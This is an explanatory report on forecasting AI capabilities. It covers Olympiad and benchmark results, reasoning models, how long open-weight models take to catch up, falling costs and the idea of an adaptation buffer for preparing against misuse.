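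OpenAI's score was its own claim, while Google quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming its 35 points, as Dawn (2025) reported. Google's announcement, carried by IT-Online, also said that IMO coordinators, who agree the contestants' marks, had officially graded and certified its results.

Some people at the event disputed the word "officially". *IMO 2025* (2025), a personal account of the contest, calls such claims "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual coordinators is very different from a process that all the officials have endorsed. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. For human contestants, coordinators use confidential marking schemes, hear from the team leaders and confer to keep marks consistent. Dolinar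 said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, according to The Sizzle.

The dispute over marking matters fairly little for dating the capability, because outsiders could read the proofs. The lack of information about methods matters more, because nobody outside the companies could check how much computing power the systems used or how many attempts they made.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the golds revealed little new ability. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 50 means "brutal". The systems solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25 and failed the sixth, which was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, but the 2025 contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so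 the new systems couldn't show whether they could match it. The jury member's description of the 2015 contest fits 2025 almost exactly, since the systems scored 35 points and a combinatorics problem was far out of their reach.

Public signs had also appeared in the months before. In March 2025 every model did badly at first on the American national olympiad, but Epoch AI's analyst wrote at the time that minor improvements might be enough to solve many of the problems. In May Google reported that Deep Think had solved one of that olympiad's problems, rated 30. When MathArena ran released models on the IMO problems in July, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the one rated 25 and came close on two others. MathArena had the model write 32 solutions and judge them against each other in a knockout tournament, then took the best result of four such tournaments.

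These signs suggested that gold would come fairly soon, but total scores made this less clear. No released model in MathArena's tests reached 40% of the marks, compared with the 83% that Google and OpenAI reported. Anyone who judged the frontier by released models would have thought it was much further from gold than it was. Epoch AI concedes that the unreleased models showed a real advance in reliability, since they solved five problems without logical errors and had only one submission for each.

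AI may have been able to win gold at the IMO before July 2025. A professor at UCLA claimed to have got all five solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro with better prompting and no extra training. Nobody had independently verified this when Epoch AI wrote, and he made the attempt after the contest. If he was right, a model already on sale before the IMO could have won gold. Because the IMO takes place only once a year, any ability that appears between contests seems to arrive in July.

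The market on Christiano's bet jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement and later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, with Christiano's agreement.

### From closed models to twelve cents

Google first gave a version of its gold-level model to mathematicians and other trusted testers. A lighter, weaker version of Deep Think was publicly available within three weeks of the announcement. Epoch AI's analyst tried it six times on an older Olympiad problem rated 35, and it failed each time.

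In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which appears to have been the first open-weight model at gold level. DeepSeek reported that the model solved five of the six 2025 problems, the same number as the two closed systems. The diffusion lag was therefore about four months. However, the score was DeepSeek's own claim, and the problems and their solutions had been public since July, so the test was less strict than taking the exam when it was new.

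Contestants sat the 2026 IMO papers in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. A week later, two Chinese companies, the social-media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) and Huawei, announced perfect scores of 42, which seven of the 666 human contestants also achieved. According to Xiaohongshu, the companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, worked to a time limit without human help, and sent their solutions to the IMO organisers for marking. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, adds that Xiaohongshu's model was the lightest of a family of three and that the company promised to make it open-source soon.

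Other models did as well in less formal tests. Deedy Das, an American investor, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42 points. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents marked those answers, and that only the two Chinese entries had official marks. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a comparison by the programming-tools company Cline, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 42 points, at a cost of $3.23. It gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 only 35, although Das reported full marks for the same model. The answers could have differed, or the marking could have, and either would be a reason to treat unofficial scores as approximate.

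| Date | System | Score | Basis for the score | Access at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 | Google DeepMind's announcement | Closed |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 of 42 | OpenAI's own claim | Closed |
| July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | 35 of 42 | IMO president's confirmation, quoted by Google | Trusted testers first |
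| November 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 5 of 6 problems from 2025 | DeepSeek's own claim | Open-weight |
| July 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 and Huawei's Celia | 42 of 42 | Official marking, according to Xiaohongshu and Jurnalul | Xiaohongshu's in beta, with open release promised |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 of 42 | Cline's own test | On sale |

Cline paid twelve cents, the figure in its title, for DeepSeek V4 Flash to score 30 points on the 2026 IMO. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives that year's gold boundary as 29, so this would count as a gold. But the model fully solved only three problems and got its other nine points from partial credit. The same score would have missed the 2025 gold boundary of 35. A forecaster who had asked only about "gold" would record the same milestone for both years, although the 2025 systems fully solved five problems.

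### FrontierMath Tier 4 and research mathematics

Epoch AI built FrontierMath as a much harder test than school contests, and its hardest problems make up Tier 4. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched with 50 problems in July 2025, and 48% by May 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

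The last two scores are not directly comparable because the benchmark changed between them. In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which has 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. So the May score may have understated what models could do, and some of the rise to 97.6% may come from the corrections. Someone extending the trend in May could not have known how much the errors affected the score.

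In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, MATH scores rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in about ten months. Tier 4 scores rose from about 5% to 48% in about the same time during that benchmark's first year. LAMBADA had made a similar jump. An outsider in July 2025 who knew this history could have assigned a decent probability to a score near 50% within a year. But people remember the benchmarks where scores rose quickly. To know how often a new benchmark makes such a jump, a forecaster would also need to count the ones where scores stayed near zero.

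Repeated attempts gave a more specific sign. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten will solve it at least once in 20 attempts with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Scores from pooled attempts can therefore show an ability before it is reliable enough to raise the single-attempt score. Late in 2025, a commenter on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* cited an Epoch AI estimate that all the leading models together might solve up to 70% of FrontierMath with unlimited attempts at each problem. The estimate covered the benchmark in general, so it wasn't a direct forecast for Tier 4. The commenter concluded that a single model could arguably reach that score with more resources and no new abilities.

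Research mathematics is harder to forecast this way, because no one has an answer key. In May 2026 an Epoch AI essay argued that the classic kind of reasoning benchmark was finished. It proposed that new tests would have to give up at least one familiar feature, such as being quick to do, easy to mark or easier for human experts than for AI. Proving a publishable theorem is neither quick nor easy to mark. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page collects its work on the subject.

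The best-documented forecast here dates from mid-January 2026, when the newsletter Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by the summer AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems. The forecaster first decided that the prediction had clearly failed, then found on closer inspection that the case was more ambiguous. Journals can take a year or more to review a paper, so AI may produce a proof good enough for a top journal long before a published paper settles the question.

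## Reasoning models and the knowledge held inside laboratories

During 2024, language models became much better at mathematics, programming and logic puzzles within a few months, mainly because OpenAI began training its models to reason at length before answering and gave them more computing power to do so. A forecaster who watched only the size of training runs would have missed the change. Some people inside OpenAI probably expected this improvement ten months before the first of these *reasoning models* went on sale.

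### From Q* to o3

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. According to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), several researchers had written to the board beforehand about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. One of Reuters' two anonymous sources said that some people at OpenAI saw a possible breakthrough in a project called Q*. The source said that its model, given vast computing resources, could solve certain mathematical problems, and that this made researchers very optimistic even though the problems were only at grade-school level. Reuters could not verify the claims or see the letter.

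Outsiders had a few other hints. The day before his dismissal, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had recently watched OpenAI "push the veil of ignorance back". ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) later pointed out that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had hinted in June 2023 that his company was researching a related idea. None of these hints gave outsiders a score to extrapolate from or a date.

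OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) also gave results for the stronger o1, which customers could not use until 5 December. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems, o1-preview solved 45% and o1 solved 74%. Outsiders therefore knew what o1 could do nearly three months before they could use it. Q* was probably an early stage of the same work, although OpenAI's announcement did not mention it. OpenAI announced results for the next model, o3, on 20 December and released a changed version of it in April 2025.

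### How a model learns to reason

A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes on its way to an answer. Users could already get one from older models by telling them to work step by step. OpenAI improved o1's chains with *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts. Usually, the model tries the same problem many times, and training then makes reasoning that led to right answers more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

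The method requires a way to check answers but not a written-out ideal solution, so it works best in mathematics and programming. OpenAI disclosed few details of its own algorithm. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) suggests that o1's rewards probably came from automatic checks in those fields and from human labels elsewhere.

According to OpenAI, o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, and to try a different approach when one wasn't working. These skills matter a great deal in long tasks. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, a model that learned to repair four-fifths of its mistakes would go from 90% to 98% accuracy per step. It would then finish the task 67% of the time instead of 12%, even if it knew no more about the subject than before.

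### What more inference compute buys

A trained model can use more inference compute by writing a longer chain of thought or making more attempts. OpenAI found that each tenfold increase in o1's inference compute raised its accuracy on AIME by roughly the same number of points.

Extra attempts help only if there is a way to choose among them. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on AIME. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to pick from 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Taking the most common answer works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common of 64. But if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, this method makes the result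 worse.

OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils. It scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, which put it at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, so whether OpenAI had a gold-level model in September 2024 depends on how many submissions one considers fair.

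A careful reader could have expected gains of this kind. A few weeks after the Q* report, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training. They included better prompts, access to tools such as a web browser, and methods for choosing among several answers. To compare them, the review estimated a *compute-equivalent gain*:

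gain = C′ / C

C is the training compute of the model that uses the technique. C′ is the training compute that a model without the technique would need to do equally well. A gain of 5 means that the technique improves performance on that benchmark as much as using five times the training compute would.

Most of the gains were above 5. In one experiment, a model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical problem, and researchers trained a copy of the model to pick the best one, for a gain of more than 26. Training the copy used about 0.05% as much compute as training the original model, but answering a question took about 200 times as much compute as before. In another case, a program that let GPT-3.5 test its code and learn from failures raised its HumanEval score above GPT-4's, using about 80 times the usual inference compute.

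Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also limited to certain tasks. Teaching a model to use a calculator and other tools gave a gain of more than 20 on some mathematical tests, but no significant improvement in translation, even though one of the tools was a translator. They predicted that cheap improvements would continue but did not say when a big one would arrive. They suggested that developers use a "safety buffer", adding protections before a model reaches a dangerous level in tests, because someone may later find a way to make it more capable.

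### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of tests meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids. It has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In September 2024 o1-preview scored 18%, and in December a preview of o3 scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much compute, o3 reached 87.5%.

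Part of o3's score may have come from practice, since OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize estimates that o3 cost $26 a puzzle for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher one, while people solved the puzzles for about $5 each. The o3 that customers got in April 2025 was a different model with less compute available, and it did not match the 75.7% reported in December 2024. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives it 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned too few answers for a reliable score.

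GPT-4o's 5% score understated what the model could do. By September 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had reached 43% with the same model by having it write 2,048 short programs for each puzzle, then running them to see which reproduced the examples. His accuracy also rose with the logarithm of the number of programs. ARC Prize described this result in its article on o1 and noted how closely it matched OpenAI's curve. But it expected systems like o1 to struggle with puzzles that required entirely new reasoning and concluded that AI needed new ideas, and three months later it called o3's result surprising.

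### Why a score near zero says little about timing

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a benchmark score as an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%.

Suppose that the best model scores 1% on two benchmarks and that capability grows by one unit a year. If α is 4 on the first benchmark, the score will reach 50% in about 14 months. If α is 1 on the second, it will take more than four and a half years. After three months the scores would be 2.7% and 1.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce on a test with 100 puzzles. A forecaster needs scores from the steep part of the curve to estimate α and D, and there are none at the start. Ho and colleagues suspect that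 their own method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make the dates it predicts for them too late.

The three versions of ARC-AGI show how much the wait can vary.

| Version | Early scores | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% in 2020, 5% in 2024 | 75.7% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2.9% in April 2025 | 84.6% in February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% in March 2026 | 62.7% in September 2026 |

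Scores on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark stayed at 5% or below for about four years. On the second version, the record rose from under 3% to 84.6% in ten months. ARC Prize designs each new version to be hard for current models, so a very low score at launch mostly shows that the design worked as intended.

The third version replaces the grids with games. A model has to explore an unfamiliar game and infer its rules and goal without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The score for each level depends on how many actions the model needed compared with people (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A model that finishes a level by long trial and error gets little credit, so a score of 0.5% does not mean that models could complete only one level in 200.

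GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 7.8%. Later that month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's new model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. An outsider who waited for a score clearly above the bottom of the scale had about six weeks' warning of Astra's result.

Astra's score also depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. In the standard harness, the model can save notes and carry them forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Astra scored 99.9% with this adapter, for about $19,000 instead of $26,000. It still scored 96.7% with the reasoning effort set to none, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

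News reports, including The Next Web's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. If a similar adapter would have helped earlier models as much, some of the apparent jump in September had been possible for months.

### A faster trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it is less affected when models score near zero on any single test. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-holders among reasoning and non-reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026. The non-reasoning line rises 6 points a year, and the reasoning line rises 14. On the non-reasoning line, AI would have reached GPT-5's score of 150 around the middle of 2027, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

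Reasoning models probably don't explain the whole difference. Epoch AI counts nearly every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the faster trend also includes all the other improvements since then. Progress among non-reasoning models had been speeding up as well. Their highest score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year, though each score is uncertain by several points. Ho and colleagues tested an earlier version of the data for a change in the rate of progress and found that it became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, five months before o1-preview.

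Outsiders could have noticed such a change fairly soon, but not with much confidence. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the rate of progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the simulated progress was steady.

They also found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Epoch AI's newer analysis, which leaves out models from before 2023, implies a considerably larger error. Even so, the overall trend at least gave forecasters reason to expect steady improvement, while the ARC-AGI scores did not.

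### How far ahead insiders are

People who work at a laboratory can try its models before the public hears about them. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the value of this advantage in a 2026 post, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He would value all the private information an employee of a frontier company normally gets as much as seeing now what he would otherwise learn about 2.5 months later. The median answer from company staff he asked was similar.

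Shlegeris isn't very sure of the figure and would like someone to do a proper survey. He regularly talks to researchers at the companies, so he hears more than most outsiders. Insiders would have a larger advantage over someone who reads only public announcements.

The estimated lead time covers everything that would help him make AI go well, not just capabilities. He thinks the most valuable private knowledge is about how companies train models to behave safely and how far their leaders can be trusted. Early knowledge of capabilities matters less to him, and technical secrets matter least, partly because open-weight models reveal a good deal about how companies train their systems.

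Insiders' lead over the public in learning about new capabilities has varied a lot. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it, and Shlegeris says it kept o1 secret for ten months. He thinks competition has since shortened these delays, and that employees no longer learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders. Even when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it published test results one month after its staff began using the model. An average lead of 2.5 months can therefore be consistent with insiders usually knowing little more than outsiders but occasionally knowing something very important.

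The ten months for o1 run from the Q* report to the release of o1-preview. The report described a model that could do grade-school mathematics, and nothing public shows that OpenAI already had one that could solve 74% of AIME problems. Insiders did have a promising method, and at some point they also measured how performance rose with thinking time, which o1's researchers discuss in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. So insiders may have had close to ten months of advance notice, but the disclosure lag for o1's scores was probably shorter.

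Insiders have been surprised too. Shlegeris writes that the reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it. They knew what the model could do, but not how many people would want to use it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, was much better than most staff at American AI companies had expected.

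Employees of AI companies mostly get advance notice of their own company's work. They learn about competitors' work when everyone else does, and some projects are secret even from colleagues. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

### Whether the gap will grow

Acharya and Delaney (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, are more worried about what laboratories keep to themselves. They open with an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level in mathematics in July 2025 and that the company did not plan to release for months. They argue that a company whose model speeds up its research has good reason not to sell that model to competitors. The gap between internal and public models could then widen, and companies might never release some of their most capable systems.

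This is compatible with Shlegeris's low estimate, because he counts what outsiders know, while Acharya and Delaney count what outsiders can use. OpenAI announced its mathematics result within days of the contest, long before anyone outside the company could try the model. Anthropic also delayed public access to Mythos. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) dates the start of internal use to 24 February 2026 and notes that the public still had no access four months later.

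A published score is enough to update a forecast, but it is less useful to someone who wants to test their own network against the model. The company also decides which scores to publish.

Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the short term and perhaps grow much larger later. If AI sped up one company's research enough to put it clearly ahead, that company would feel less pressure to release its models, and rumours might stop reaching outsiders. More progress would also happen in each month of secrecy. At 14 ECI points a year, progress over 2.5 months is about 3 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. At three times that rate, it would be almost 9 points, more than the difference between o1 and GPT-5.

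People who accept this argument disagree about what to do. AI Futures Notes tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use, because the public and most of the government might otherwise learn too late that AI had begun to automate AI research. The post concedes that early release makes misuse easier in the short run and helps competitors catch up.

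Acharya and Delaney would use the delay as an adaptation buffer, for example by letting cybersecurity firms find and repair flaws with internal models before attackers can use public ones. AI Futures Notes argues that such limited access loses most of the benefits of a public release, because people discover what a model can do through wide use. Greenblatt's 43% with GPT-4o supports this, since anyone could use that model.

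## How soon others had it: DeepSeek-R1 and open-weight models

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It came a little over four months after o1-preview and less than seven weeks after customers could first use the stronger o1.

### What R1 matched

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with the 74% that OpenAI had reported for o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, the paper reports 71.5% for R1, while Epoch AI lists o1 at 75%. Both models scored 84% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Different organisations ran these tests, so differences of a few points mean little.

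R1 was less impressive on work that a program can't quickly check. It could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and existing models were better at producing output in a fixed format. On software engineering tests, it did only slightly better than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base, because those tests take a long time to run and DeepSeek had done little training on them. OpenAI had also announced a newer model, o3, a month before R1 came out.

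DeepSeek described how it trained the model, which OpenAI had not done for o1. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program rewards the ones that reach the right result in the right format, and the training method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Suppose four answers are right and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training uses these numbers to decide how strongly to reinforce or discourage each answer. If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore relies on problems the model can already solve occasionally.

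DeepSeek first applied this method alone to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training to produce R1. Another company could do much the same with hard questions, an automatic checker and enough computing power.

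DeepSeek may also have had unintended help from OpenAI. Guo and colleagues found that the web pages they used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They write that they did not add this text on purpose, but the base model may have learned indirectly from stronger models.

Training one model on another's output is called *distillation*, and DeepSeek used it to make smaller versions of R1. One of these, with about 33 billion parameters, scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, four months after OpenAI's o1-mini reached that score. A model of the same size and family without this training scored 47%. The lag was longer on MMLU-Pro, where the distilled model scored 74% eight months after GPT-4o did.

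### Four ways to measure the lag

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind on its capabilities index, the ECI, and measured how much later open-weight models reached each level of capability. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months). Epoch AI's summary gives the average as three months.

Individual lags varied much more than this interval suggests. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model from the summer of 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

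For 2026, Epoch AI used a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the record-holder was not significantly better than that model. To allow for error in the index, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with the record-holder if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

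This gave an average lag of four months. A 5% standard is generous to the open-weight models, and the average lag rises to six months if they must have the higher score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. That is higher than GPT-5's 150.0 but lower than the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on the strict rule, though it may have been level with Gemini 3 Pro on the generous one, since each score is uncertain by several points.

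Another analysis from 2026 used 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measured the time between the first closed model to cross it and the first open-weight model to do so. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

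Few of these benchmarks had results for every important model, so an AI model judged which crossings to count, and the analysts overruled some of its decisions. People who run private tests tend to use outside companies to run open-weight models, so that the developers don't see the questions. If those companies set a model up badly, it will score lower than it should. The method also counts a gap only once an open-weight model has closed it, so capabilities that no open-weight model has reached don't raise the average.

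Even so, the difference between public and private tests is probably real. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and suggests that their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. It adds that leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Its own figure of four months may be too low for both reasons.

All three of these measures include open-weight models of any size, but many people who could download a large one don't have a computer that can run it. R1's base model has 671 billion parameters. Even compressed to about half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of a dozen top gaming graphics cards.

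Epoch AI therefore looked at models that fit on one such card, using data up to August 2025. An RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters. (The limit would be nearer 25 billion if the model wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning, because the card also has to store the text so far.) The lag behind the frontier depended on the measure:

- 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond
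- 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro
- 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests
- 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one

Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so Epoch AI warns that the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, although voters also reward a pleasant style.

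| Open-weight models compared | Test of having caught up | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, 2023 to October 2025 | Statistically level on the ECI | 3.5 months |
| Any size, January to May 2026 | Statistically level on the ECI | 4 months |
| Any size, January to May 2026 | Higher score on the ECI | 6 months |
| Any size, 2026 | Same threshold on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Any size, 2026 | Same threshold on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
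| Small enough for one gaming card, to August 2025 | Trend lines on four measures | 6–12 months |

### One capability, month by month

Suppose that a laboratory publishes results for a new capability in month 0. These averages then give a rough calendar.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| −7 to −1 | The laboratory has the capability. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before disclosing it, and Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for one. |
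| 0 | The laboratory publishes its results. |
| 4–6 | An open-weight model does as well on public benchmarks. |
| 6–12 | A model that fits on one gaming card does as well, mostly judged by public benchmarks. |
| 8–10 | A large open-weight model does as well on private benchmarks. |

Private benchmarks better predict how a model handles unfamiliar problems, so months 8 to 10 are the best guess for when an open-weight model really has the capability. A hospital preparing for a new kind of attack should still aim to be ready by month 4, because if the first open-weight model is weaker than its scores, the hospital will only have finished early.

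These averages describe general ability. A particular capability may not follow them, because a company can choose to train for one skill. DeepSeek, for example, built a model for mathematics that matched the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025 about four months later.

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, break the process into two steps:

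p = f_a(f_h(i))

A developer invests i dollars. The function f_h converts the money into computing operations and improves as chips get better. The function f_a converts the operations into performance, p, and improves as researchers find better methods.

Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips for AI doubled their performance per dollar roughly every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed for this task every nine months. Over four years, the two trends together would cut the cost about 160-fold, from $1,000 to about $6. They therefore explain nearly all of the fall, and better methods contributed most of it.

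Pilz and colleagues say these gains have two effects. More people can afford a given level of performance (the *access effect*), and a given budget buys more performance (the *performance effect*). In 2020, training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If costs keep falling at that rate, a company with $10 million can train a capability that costs $100 million today in two years, and a research group with $100,000 can do so in six. But after two years, a company still spending $100 million will get what would have cost $1 billion at the start, and it will probably be the first to reach the next capability.

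At that rate, the compute needed falls by only about a third in four months. Efficiency alone would therefore produce a four-month lag only if the follower used about two-thirds as much compute as the leader. Some followers seem to use far less. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 was trained with about an eleventh as much compute as GPT-5, though Epoch AI calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Distillation, published methods and tuning to public tests probably explain much of the difference.

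The basic model leaves out these shortcuts because it assumes everyone has the same methods and can use only models they train themselves. It also assumes constant budgets. Pilz and colleagues discuss what happens when these assumptions fail. Leaders have increased their spending much faster than others and become more secretive about their methods, both of which widen the gap. But when a leader publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train one.

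Leaders also lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. Similarly, a laboratory that already scores the Olympiad's maximum of 42 points can't use a better model to stay ahead there.

### The price of using a model

A trained model also costs money to run. Companies usually charge by the token, and the price per token can fall a long way while the price of a finished task rises. Suppose that an older model charges $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, for a cost of one cent. A newer reasoning model charges $1 per million but writes 20,000 tokens, which costs two cents. The price per token has fallen by 90% and the price per answer has doubled. (The prices are invented, but Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens.)

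Epoch AI also found that the average length of an answer was growing fivefold a year for reasoning models and 2.2-fold for others. At that rate, a reasoning model's price per token would have to fall by 80% a year just to keep the price per answer constant. Longer answers are often better, so a fixed capability isn't necessarily getting more expensive. To measure the cost of a fixed capability, an analyst has to hold the result constant and include the cost of failed attempts. If a model succeeds once in four tries, each success costs about four times as much as a single try.

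Cline's comparison of models on the 2026 Olympiad has the same difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Flash was far cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone who needs all six proofs can't use it as a substitute.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner argues that falling costs should change what governments try to control. The most capable systems of the day, known as the frontier, stay expensive, so a government can keep track of the few companies that build them. But any fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, gets cheaper every year, so a government trying to contain it would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear weapons needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

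She therefore rejects keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation indefinitely, and would rather make the best use of the adaptation buffer. She suggests two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay wide availability, for example by keeping new frontier models closed for a while, and researchers can get better at forecasting specific dangerous capabilities, so that preparations start earlier. She approves of companies running trials to see how much their models help people with dangerous tasks.

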